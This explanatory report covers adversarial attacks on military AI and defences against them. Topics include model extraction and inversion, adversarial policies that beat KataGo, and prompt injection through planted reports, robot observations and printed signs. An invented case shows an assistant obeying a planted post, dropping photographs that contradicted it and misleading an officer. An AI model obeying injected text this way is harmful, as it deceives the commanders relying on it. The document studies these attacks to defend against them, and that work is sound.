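Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by sending it inputs and recording the answers. An attacker can copy the four-pixel detector with five pictures if it returns exact scores. An all-black picture scores 0.27, so z is −1 and the attacker learns that the detector subtracts 1. With only the first pixel at full brightness, the score is 0.73 and z is 1, so the first weight must be 2. The attacker finds the other weights with three more pictures.

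A large network has millions of parameters, too many to recover with such a short calculation. An attacker would more likely use the model's answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly. Even answers limited to "truck" or "no truck" help an attacker, who can alter a picture step by step until the answer changes. Smith and Ingram describe the Hop-Skip-Jump attack, which uses this method to estimate where a model's answer changes and needs few queries to refine an altered picture.

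Querying a drone in flight is much harder. The opponent can't feed it pictures and can only watch which trucks it attacks, so the opponent may lose a truck with each query. Extraction is a more realistic threat if the opponent can buy the same product, has captured one, or can reach a server that runs the model.

A model's answers can also reveal whether a particular picture was in its training data, because models are often more confident about pictures they have trained on. Smith and Ingram call this membership inference. If a model is unusually confident about one photograph of a new missile launcher, the launcher's owner might conclude that the enemy had obtained the photograph, and start looking for the person who leaked it.

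### Reconstructing the training data

In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover a model's training data. In a typical version, the attacker starts with an arbitrary picture and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the model's score for "tank", until the picture shows what the model associates with tanks. Newer methods add a generative network to keep the picture realistic.

*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that scores this risk automatically. It reconstructs pictures for each of the model's classes and calculates four percentages. Quality loss is the share of reconstructed pictures that a separately trained model assigns to the right class. Feature loss is how often the class can be inferred from captions that a vision-language model (one that handles both pictures and text)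 writes for the pictures. Label loss is how often such a model matches the pictures to the right class name. Model stealing loss is how well a copy trained with the reconstructed pictures performs on the original training data. An average below 55 counts as low risk and one above 65 as high.

The researchers tested a classifier for five kinds of military vehicle, including tanks and air-defence systems. They ran the program once with general-purpose tools and once after tuning them on the vehicle pictures.

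| Measure | General tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | 100 | 97 |
| Feature loss | 15 | 28 |
| Label loss | 26 | 33 |
| Model stealing loss | 23 | 26 |
| Average | 41 | 46 |

Both averages fall in the low band and still overstate how much the attack recovered. Quality loss was close to 100 because the method keeps only pictures that the target model already assigns to the right class. Shumaker and colleagues acknowledge that quality loss doesn't capture what the pictures show. Without this measure, the averages would be 21 and 29, and random guessing among five classes would score about 20. The stolen copies classified only 25% and 29% of new test pictures correctly, compared with about 70% for the original.

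A more accurate classifier might reveal more, since Shumaker and colleagues attribute the military classifier's low risk scores partly to its modest accuracy. On everyday photographs, a model with the same architecture reached 95% accuracy and a risk score of 69, while one with a different architecture had a risk score of 56 under the same conditions. Architecture can therefore affect how much an attacker recovers. The military classifier still scored as low risk even though the researchers tuned their tools on its own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

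An attacker can show a captured model pictures of tanks, launchers and lorries and note which output responds to each. This reveals what the model was trained to detect, without the need for inversion.

### Secrecy as a defence

Encryption would have made the drone's files harder for the examiners in Zaporizhzhia to read. But a drone without a radio link has to carry the key to run its own model. A force could store the key in memory that is erased when the power goes off, though a drone that lands with its battery connected might still hold it. The model is also exposed while it runs. Smith and Ingram cite an attack in which someone with physical access copies an entire neural network from the unencrypted data passing to and from a graphics processor.

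Query limits slow the extraction of a model from a server. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 answers and the server allows each account 500 a day. Extraction then takes 100 days with one account but only 10 with ten. On a captured drone, a limit is useful only if the opponent can't remove it. The defender can also withhold the scores and return only labels, which makes each answer less informative. But sensor-fusion software may need those scores.

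RAND also tested shuffling the pixels of every picture before the classifier received it, in an order that an attacker would find difficult to replicate. According to Zhang and colleagues, this made attacks much less effective regardless of what else the attacker knew about the model, but they give no figure. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20%, because such networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys. It is unclear whether accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, from 73% to 53%, or by a fifth, to about 58%.

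Shuffling sacrifices a lot of accuracy for a defence that helps only when somebody attacks. Without it, the classifier was right 73% of the time on ordinary pictures and 18% of the time under an attack by someone who knew nothing about the classifier. Even if shuffling made the attack ineffective, it would improve overall accuracy only if the opponent altered more than 27% of the pictures, or more than 36% if shuffling lowered accuracy to 53%. The shuffling order also acts as a key, and a captured drone would contain it.

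A defender can also keep spare models. It splits its training data into several parts, trains a model on each, and deploys one. If somebody steals that model's parameters, the defender replaces it with a spare. In RAND's test with three models, each was right only 10–12% of the time when attacked by someone who knew nothing about it, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The single model's accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had its parameters. Keeping spares therefore raises accuracy under attack by 2–4 percentage points if there is a theft, but lowers it by 6–8 points if there is none. On these figures, spares are worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 60–80%, and the defender also has to notice the theft. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method usually does more harm than good.

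Training every spare on all the data but giving each a different architecture would probably be better. After a theft, the opponent would hold a model trained on the same data as its replacement but with a different architecture. This closely resembles the "training data only" case in RAND's table, where accuracy under attack was 16%. RAND did not test such a reserve, and developing several architectures would cost more.

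### What an intruder would do

RAND didn't assess attacks that alter pixels inside the defender's computers, because the attacker would first have to break in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could make such changes subtly and keep access to the network. But an intruder also has the more destructive options mentioned earlier, which is a good reason not to worry much about altered pixels. Smith and Ingram likewise write that, for someone with access, ordinary tampering with the AI part of a system is often more practical than a computed attack. An intruder could, for example, slow the software down or change the step that adjusts pictures before the model receives them.

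An intruder can sometimes do more harm by copying a model than by destroying it. Staff will soon notice a wiped server and can restore it from a backup, but they may not notice the copying, and the attacker's engineers can then spend months computing a pattern that fools the model. Stealing the model is most useful when attacks computed on a substitute model transfer badly to the real one, as with the cascade umbrellas.

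AI systems that can do more of the work of hacking would make it easier to break into networks that hold military models. Stealing a model would become more attractive compared with training a substitute, but intruders wouldn't necessarily become more likely to steal a model than to wipe the server, because both would become easier. Attackers could also try many more targets. Suppose 100 contractors each hold a copy of the model or its training data, and an attempt to break into any one of them has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries all 100 has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Human hackers might need years to do this, but automated attempts could run at the same time. Armed forces rarely publish what it takes to enter their networks, so it is hard to say how much easier break-ins have become.

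A drone like the Molniya has no antenna through which an intruder could reach it, so cheaper hacking helps attackers less after launch. They would have to get in earlier, through the developer's network or the computer that loads the model onto the drone.

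## Attacks on learned control policies and language-model assistants

Most of the models described so far recognise objects, and a person or a simpler program then decides what to do. Other AI systems choose or recommend the action. An attacker can make such a system engage the wrong drone or recommend the wrong road even when it has recognised every object correctly.

### Policies, states and rewards

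Engineers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a program that chooses which drone each of several weapons engages when a swarm attacks a defended site. The state is the current situation, including the positions and types of the drones and the condition of the weapons. The reward is the score, which might fall whenever a drone damages the site. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over a whole battle. In hundreds of simulated attacks, the learned policy kept average damage lower than hand-written rules did.

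An attacker can corrupt what a learned control policy observes, for example by feeding false drone positions into the radar data. The attacker can also leave those observations accurate and behave in a way that the policy handles badly. In an invented example, the policy always engages the nearest drones first. The attacker could circle a few cheap drones just inside the weapons' range until the ammunition runs out, and then send in the rest.

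### False observations in a simulated battle

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) tested the first kind of attack on a program that commands a whole force. The team, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, used a version of the strategy game StarCraft II with realistic terrain and military units. In the TigerClaw scenario, which army instructors designed, the program's Blue force must cross a dry riverbed that is passable at only two points and defeat the Red force behind it. In the NTC scenario, Blue defends Fort Irwin in California against a Red attack.

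The program receives a 256-by-256-pixel image of the map and a list of 287 numbers, such as the health of each unit. It commands five groups, including tanks, scouts and aviation. For each group in turn, it chooses to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map. It gains 10 points for every Red unit destroyed and loses 10 for every Blue one. In TigerClaw, it also gains 10 for each unit that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for each that retreats. The main version learned from about 134,000 simulated battles.

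The researchers then altered the observations with the fast gradient sign method. This method needs a correct answer to push the model away from. A battle has no correct answer, so they used the program's preferred action instead. They found that an ε of 0.1 did the most damage of any change size that a person checking the map might still overlook.

In TigerClaw, the altered observations made Blue's units move back and forth on the spot or attack areas with no enemy. Blue's aviation, which is critical to winning this scenario, finished with 2% of its health, while Red's finished with 77%. In the NTC scenario, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map and lost only slightly more units than usual, but Red survived largely intact. A test that counted only Blue's losses would have missed most of the damage, because Blue was the defending force and failed by avoiding the fight.

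The attack hardly affected one version of the program, which had learned TigerClaw with a different training method and played badly even without interference. When the researchers stopped training with the better method early, the half-trained program was similarly resistant. Dabholkar and colleagues found that altered observations seldom changed what these weak programs did. This is a poor sort of robustness, since a program that ignores false observations in this way can't make use of accurate ones either.

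The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the policy's parameters and can intercept and change every observation before the program receives it, which amounts to a successful break-in. The study doesn't compare the computed changes with random noise of the same size in actual battles, so noise alone may account for some of the lost reward.

*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an attacker could reconstruct a drone's avoidance policy without stealing it, using ADS-B, the unencrypted broadcasts in which aircraft report their position and speed. The attacker would record how the drone reacts to obstacles and train a model to react the same way, which is a form of model extraction. This attack suits civilian airspace better than a battlefield, where a drone would presumably not broadcast its position.

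Training on altered observations can help drones resist attacks they didn't meet in training. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, simulated drones that had trained only on computed disturbances kept steadier distances from obstacles under false satellite-navigation signals than drones without that training. However, the attacker in that test didn't adapt to the defence.

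### The Go program that lost to a bad player

The best evidence for the second kind of attack, which researchers call an adversarial policy, comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move.

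In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use the network's parameters.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures it. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the new attacker won 97.3% of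 1,000 games. At ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateurs at Go and beats KataGo only because it has found positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. An officer who relied on a similar estimate from a planning program would get no useful warning.

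Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but using the trick afterwards took almost none. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He also used it to beat Leela Zero, a different superhuman program. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so a person who understood the trick could adapt it better than the program that found it.

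### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including ring positions in a small share of its practice games. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against that version, and it won 47% of games, this time with KataGo using 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently, in case the weakness came from the old type. Each row of the table is a different attacker, trained after the repair.

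| Repair | Defender's search steps per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Four of the five attackers use variations on the ring that a human player would find no harder to defend against than the original. The attacker in the first row instead gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then forbid KataGo from taking a stone back.

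The repairs helped somewhat. The attacker that won 81% of games against 512 search steps won only 4% against 4,096, so extra search can defeat some attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the damage. But a repair works against the last attacker, and somebody can then train another one. In two of these cases, that took about 5% of the computing that the defender had used. A drone's policy stays fixed between updates, which gives an opponent the same advantage. *ASGARD* cites a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which retraining a policy against a learned attacker reduced the attacker's success but did not end it.

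How far this applies to war depends mostly on how much the attacker and the targeted program can each practise. The Go attacker needed a huge number of games against a copy of its victim, in a simulator that reproduces Go perfectly. A military attacker would have to capture, steal or buy the policy and then simulate the battlefield well enough for a trick to work outside the simulator, which is much harder. However, the Go attacker could only place stones or pass. An enemy force has far more ways to behave, and the program it targets will have practised against a smaller share of them.

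### Swarms and bystanders

Drones that fly close together have to react to one another, so an attacker who interferes with one can disrupt the rest. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a program that searches simulated missions for this weakness. The program uses false satellite-navigation signals to shift positions by 5 or 10 metres and checks for collisions. In swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones, it found collisions more often with the larger shift and in the larger swarms. The larger swarms were denser, so the drones had less room to avoid each other. Adding drones to make up for losses may therefore make this attack easier.

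The misleading behaviour can also come from someone who isn't fighting. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained neutral agents to disrupt learned policies, in tests that included StarCraft II. PATROL, an existing defence, worked well only in a two-sided contest between one attacker and one defender, and only if the defender knew the attacker in advance. On a road, a learned policy might have to cope with civilian vehicles that move as an opponent has asked them to.

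### Prompt injection

When an officer asks a language-model assistant to summarise the night's reports, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question and the reports as one long text. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but it can't reliably distinguish its instructions from a sentence in a report that is worded like an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places such sentences in material that the model will read. Unlike a backdoor in a poisoned language model, prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to have tampered with the model.

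Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied prompt injection with simulated robots in a kitchen. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned the robots' work, such as putting food in the fridge. The researchers added text either to the task itself (direct injection) or to the robot's observations, as if a camera had read a notice on the wall (indirect injection). They tried to make the robot break a mug and an egg, or put a knife in the microwave and close the door. Some versions of the text were plain commands, while others imitated a system message or a hygiene warning.

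The injected text caused robots to take harmful actions and complete less of their real work. Text in one robot's observations also affected the others, because by default a single call to the model chose actions for all of them. Making a separate call for each robot reduced the attackers' success but didn't eliminate it. The effect could be quite different in a real robot. Nagaraja and colleagues ran each attack only five times per setting, on a small and now old model with no safety filters. They also inserted the text directly, whereas a robot reading it through a camera would misread some of it.

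Separate calls also don't help if the robots exchange messages. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) describes an attacker who can reach only one robot in a team and gets it to restate an unsupported claim as a routine progress or risk report. The claim then looks more credible to the other robots because it comes from a teammate. The same could happen in a military headquarters if one assistant summarised outside sources and another planned from the summaries.

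### A planted report and a missed deadline

Military planners usually analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, compare them and choose one. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose AI tools for these steps, including a language model that interprets the orders. They warn that mistakes in the early study of the terrain and enemy carry over into the plans built on it. The following invented case shows how an attacker could exploit this spread of errors.

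A brigade has to deliver fuel to a tank battalion before the battalion attacks at 06:00. The fuel trucks can leave at 02:30. They would arrive at 05:00 by the northern road, which crosses a bridge, or at 07:10 by the southern road. A language-model assistant reads 300 overnight reports, including posts copied from local social media. The opponent has planted a post that claims shelling has damaged the bridge and contains an instruction for the assistant to treat all other reports about the bridge as out of date.

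Two drone photographs from the same evening show the bridge intact, but the assistant leaves them out of its summary and lists the northern road as closed. It then proposes three courses of action that all use the southern road, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake. The officer on duty approves the fastest one. By the time the fuel arrives at 07:10, the battalion has either attacked without it or not attacked.

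The false claim about the bridge is ordinary deception and could have fooled a human analyst. The prompt injection is the passage that made the assistant discard the photographs. Without it, the assistant would have had one anonymous post contradicted by two recent photographs, and would probably have kept the northern road open or at least reported the conflict. The attack also depended on the deadline. If the battalion had needed the fuel by 08:00, the same wrong recommendation would only have led to some lost sleep and extra diesel use.

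### Signs that redirect drones and robots

A vision-language model can read words in a picture, so an attacker can inject text with a printed sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed such signs for three tasks. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose an empty roof over a crowded one. A drone searching for a police car had to pick the right vehicle. A driverless car had to choose an action, such as braking for pedestrians. A search program tried different wordings and colours on a set of pictures and kept what worked best.

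The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL is a smaller one that anyone can download. The signs were designed without using the new pictures.

| Task | GPT-4o, design pictures | GPT-4o, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures without a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 73% | 71% | 52% | 22% |
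| Finding the police car | 92% | 91% | 67% | 15% |
| Driving | 82% | 82% | 51% | 33% |

The last column matters because InternVL often gave the attacker's answer with no sign in view, so the sign's own effect on driving was under 20 percentage points. GPT-4o did so at most 2% of the time. It was also better at reading text, which Burbano and colleagues think is why the signs worked better on it. A more capable model may therefore be easier to attack with signs.

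The researchers also used printed signs to attack a small robot car that had another vehicle parked in front of it. GPT-4o should have told the car to stop, but told it to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the parked vehicle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a possible collision and then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. These rates come from single decisions on photographs. In a flight simulator, where the drone moved and the view kept changing, a sign diverted the drone to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs.

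Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, a poorly chosen text in the best colours worked 6% of the time, a good text in plain black and white 26%, and a good text in the best colours 73%. In the police-car search, a good text in plain colours worked 87% of the time, so an attacker could skip the search for better colours. That sign, placed on a civilian sports car, read "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". It worked as a decoy, much like a wooden missile launcher, rather than by giving the model an order.

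This attack applies to drones that use a vision-language model, not to those with only a simple detector that draws boxes around trucks, because such a detector can't interpret written sentences. The letters also have to be legible from the drone. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, as in the decal simulation described earlier, letters 10 pixels high would have to be 56 centimetres tall, which would fit easily on a flat roof but awkwardly on a truck. The attackers in the study also knew the operator's instructions to the model, which a military user would try to keep secret.

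Burbano and colleagues doubt that a robot can demand proof of who is giving an order, because on a public street it may have to obey a stranger, such as a worker directing traffic. An armed force is better placed, since it knows who may command its drones and could rule out orders from signs. But a rule against unauthorised orders wouldn't cover the sign in the flight simulator, which read "Safe to land", because that is a claim about the roof rather than an order. A drone that ignored all writing would also miss a real warning about a minefield.

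### Assistants in military use

In the clearest reported case of a language model in military use, Park and colleagues, citing recent reports, write that the US military has integrated Anthropic's Claude into its Maven Smart System, where it helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether the military was still using Claude in this way by late 2026 or how much officers relied on it. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, also say that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's planning systems are. The Ukrainian platform Griselda does similar work on intercepted messages, but the public description doesn't make clear what kind of model it uses.

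NATO was still at the research stage with language models in early 2025. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, describe one NATO group that had just finished exploring military chatbots and another that was following commercial models to identify uses for them. They also asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook and a mission report, and it did both well. When they asked it on different days which military documents it could usefully summarise, it gave different lists. Such variation makes an attack harder to notice, because an officer who gets an odd summary can't tell whether somebody planted text in the sources or the output just varied as usual.

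Published security evidence is weaker for these military assistants than for the civilian models. Johansson and Riihonen list prompt injection among the risks, but the list came from Copilot's answers. The studies with kitchen robots and printed signs were proper experiments, but neither tested an assistant that an armed force uses. They show that models of this type have the weakness, but do not establish how often an attack would get through a military system with its own filters and restricted sources.

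### What limits the harm

The most dependable safeguard is to restrict what the assistant can do. No notice on the wall could have made the kitchen robots break the mug if they had lacked a command for breaking objects. Similarly, an assistant that can draft messages but not send them can't order a convoy to move. Ordinary software should enforce the restriction, because injected text can make a model ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. The fuel truck case shows the limit of this safeguard, because the assistant there only made a recommendation.

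Separating the outside reports from the planning model would have helped more. One model could read each report and fill in a fixed form with the place, time, type of event and origin. A second model would plan from the forms and never receive the original text. The passage addressed to the software would then not reach the second model, although the false claim about the bridge still would, as one report among several. The form would have to leave out any free-text field for remarks, because that would let the passage through again.

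A check against independent information can limit false claims as well. In the data-collection simulation of Homaei and colleagues, the drones know their own positions and can calculate how strong each ground sensor's signal should be, so they can detect an attacker who exaggerates the signal loss by more than about 2.6%. They can't predict how much new data a sensor has gathered, so an attacker can falsify that figure by up to about 20% once a drone has visited the sensor. These limits hold only if the information used for checking arrives by a separate route. The record of what the drones have collected travels over their own control link. An attacker who could falsify that record too could make the two sets of figures agree exactly, and the check would find nothing.

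Armed forces cite human approval most readily as a safeguard, and the officer in the invented case did approve the plan. He saw three plans that all used the southern road, and a summary that listed the northern road as closed. To catch the mistake, he would have needed to see the two photographs or the planted post. If he had ten minutes and could read a report every 30 seconds, he could check 20 of the 300 reports. If he chose them at random, he would have a 7% chance of opening the planted post and about a 13% chance of opening at least one of the photographs.

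A better screen would show him every report that mentions the bridge, including those the assistant left out. A plain keyword search should compile that list, because an assistant that has already discarded the photographs may leave them off the list too. He could read five such reports in under three minutes, but if the plan reaches him at 02:29, he has time for only two before the trucks are due to leave.

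## Defences in the model, the system and the unit

The safeguards in the fuel-truck case left the language model unchanged. Engineers can also try to make a model harder to deceive by changing how they train it.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked pictures. At each step, the computer alters the training pictures to raise the loss as much as the rules allow. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those altered pictures. Madry and colleagues expressed this as a min-max problem, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of tests for robustness. In standard notation, it is:

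min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The model's parameters are θ, x is a training picture, y is its correct label and δ is the change to the picture. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. L is the loss, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part finds the parameters that give the lowest average loss under these changes.

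Nobody can calculate the most damaging change exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

The four-pixel truck detector, whose weights were 2, −1, 3 and −2, shows what this does to a model. Suppose training could instead produce a detector that uses only the third pixel, with a weight of 3, and subtracts 1.0.

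| Detector | Score for the original truck | Score after the worst change of 0.1 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all four pixels | 0.67 | 0.475 |
| Uses only the third pixel | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Ordinary training would choose the four-pixel detector because it gives the original truck a higher score. Adversarial training would choose the other detector, which still reports the truck at a threshold of 0.50 during an attack. But that detector ignores three clues that help when there is no attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, similarly explain that real robust models are less accurate because they give up weak signals that are useful but easy to exploit.

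### Accuracy with and without an attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For the CIFAR collections of small pictures, the attacks may change each brightness value by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the limit is 4 steps. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary ones.

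| Collection | Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top of the leaderboard | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Top of the leaderboard | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | Most robust model | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Adversarial training works against this kind of attack, but the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard still gets about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report slightly higher accuracy from their own tests, 95.8% without an attack and 75.0% with one.

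The table understates how much accuracy on unaltered pictures is lost by making a model robust. On CIFAR-10, the top robust model is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary one, but it is a much larger network and learned from an additional 300 million synthetic pictures. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, so the top robust model makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

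Robust models also need a lot of data. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 pictures alone, it correctly classified 77% of unaltered pictures and 57% of attacked ones. When 90% of the training pictures came from a synthetic set of 50 million, the figures rose to 94% and 74%, measured with a simpler attack than AutoAttack. The military collection MilCivVeh has 1,456 pictures. A force could generate synthetic tanks, but the generator would need real pictures to learn from.

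Engineers can also learn little about printed patterns from these figures. The attacks on CIFAR-10 change every pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range, whereas a printed tarpaulin changes some pixels by far more and leaves the rest unchanged. Engineers can train a model on pictures with patches in them, but *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on one kind of attack can make a model overfit to it.

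### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence is backed by a proof, not only by test results. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a National Academies study for the US Air Force, quotes Salman and colleagues as saying that a certified defence can guarantee a classifier's answer whatever an attacker puts inside one connected region of limited size.

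Voting is one way to obtain the guarantee. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide. The software makes 224 copies and hides all of each copy except a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, which starts at a different column in each copy. Strips that run off the right edge continue from the left. The model labels every copy, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, so it can change at most 50 votes.

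If "truck" gets 150 votes and "car" gets 40, the worst possible patch switches 50 votes and leaves "truck" ahead by 100 to 90, so the answer can't change. If the count is 130 to 60, a patch could in principle reverse the result, so the software can't guarantee its answer for that picture.

This defence makes the model less accurate, because a narrow strip shows little of the truck, and slower, because the model has to label many copies. Salman and colleagues found that vision transformers reduce both problems because they work well on pictures that are mostly hidden.

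The guarantee covers only one patch of a stated size, so it doesn't cover stripes over a whole truck or two separate patches. It means that such a patch won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. The guarantee also applies to a classifier, whereas a drone uses a detector, which has to find the truck first.

The size limit is a particular problem for a strike drone. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a 32-pixel patch is 1.8 metres wide. At half the distance, the same printed square is 64 pixels wide, and the guarantee no longer applies. The protection is therefore strongest at long range, where a pattern is least likely to work.

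Some proofs also cover small changes to every pixel. One small network on RobustBench is right on 44.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and provably right on 32.2% under any permitted change. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.6%, so the proof is almost as strong as it could be. But the network is wrong more than half the time even without an attack, and no force would want such a model.

### Attackers who know the defence

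Without a proof, a model's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack may reduce it. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design for a particular defence, often succeed where standard attacks fail.

Suppose an engineer protects the four-pixel detector by rounding every brightness to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero everywhere, the fast gradient sign method changes nothing, and the detector passes the test. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient. This produces the same altered picture as before, with brightnesses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Rounding doesn't change these numbers, so the score falls to 0.475 and the detector no longer reports the truck.

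The defence had only hidden the gradient, a fault that researchers call gradient masking. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, retested more than 50 defended models and found that most of the accuracy figures reported earlier were more than 10 percentage points too high. Four published defences on the RobustBench list are less than 2% accurate under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. One defence on the list fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when testers gave two of the attacks more attempts. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers computed the altered pictures on the model it was built from. A method called MeanSparse fell from 75.3% to 73.1% on CIFAR-10 after an attack that worked around a step with no useful gradient, much like the rounding above. The most robust ImageNet model in the table uses the same method, so its 62.1% may also be too high.

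The National Academies conclude that defences built for known attacks are not effective against novel ones. A defence's past results are an especially poor guide in war, because an opponent who captures a drone can study its defence and design an attack against it. Repairs to KataGo, a Go program, also failed against new attackers that researchers trained after each repair.

### Checking at several sizes and over time

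Software around the model can catch some of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the detector on the same picture at several sizes, because many patterns work only at the size they were computed for.

A drone could check each picture at full size, three-quarters size and half size. If the detector finds a truck at two sizes but not at the third, the software can report the truck or refer the picture to a person. The extra copies contain fewer pixels, so computing rises by only about 80% (0.75² + 0.5² = 0.81). However, a truck 40 pixels long is only 20 pixels long at half size, and the detector may miss it even without an attack.

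Zhang and colleagues expect this to defeat most attempts to hide an object, or at least to produce enough disagreement to prompt a review, but they don't report a test. An attacker who knows about the check can use expectation over transformation to compute a pattern for many sizes, though this usually weakens the pattern. The RAND team also suggest using one model that recognises objects at the smallest possible size. The drone can then stay further away, where a pattern has to be larger to have any effect.

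Checks over time rely on the fact that a truck seen a moment ago should still be nearby. If the detector finds a truck at 200 metres and loses it at 30, a tracker can use the truck's last position and speed to continue towards where it should be. This works well against patterns that are effective only at short range. It doesn't help if the detector never found the truck, and a tracker that keeps following a lost target for too long may guide the drone to empty road.

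Combining different kinds of sensor adds another check, with the limits described earlier.

### False alarms when nobody attacks

The National Academies write that AI models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. Engineers therefore add a separate detector for abnormal inputs, such as a brightly coloured square in an image, or a watchdog that compares the system's output with preset limits. A watchdog might flag an error if a truck's reported position jumped 100 metres in a second.

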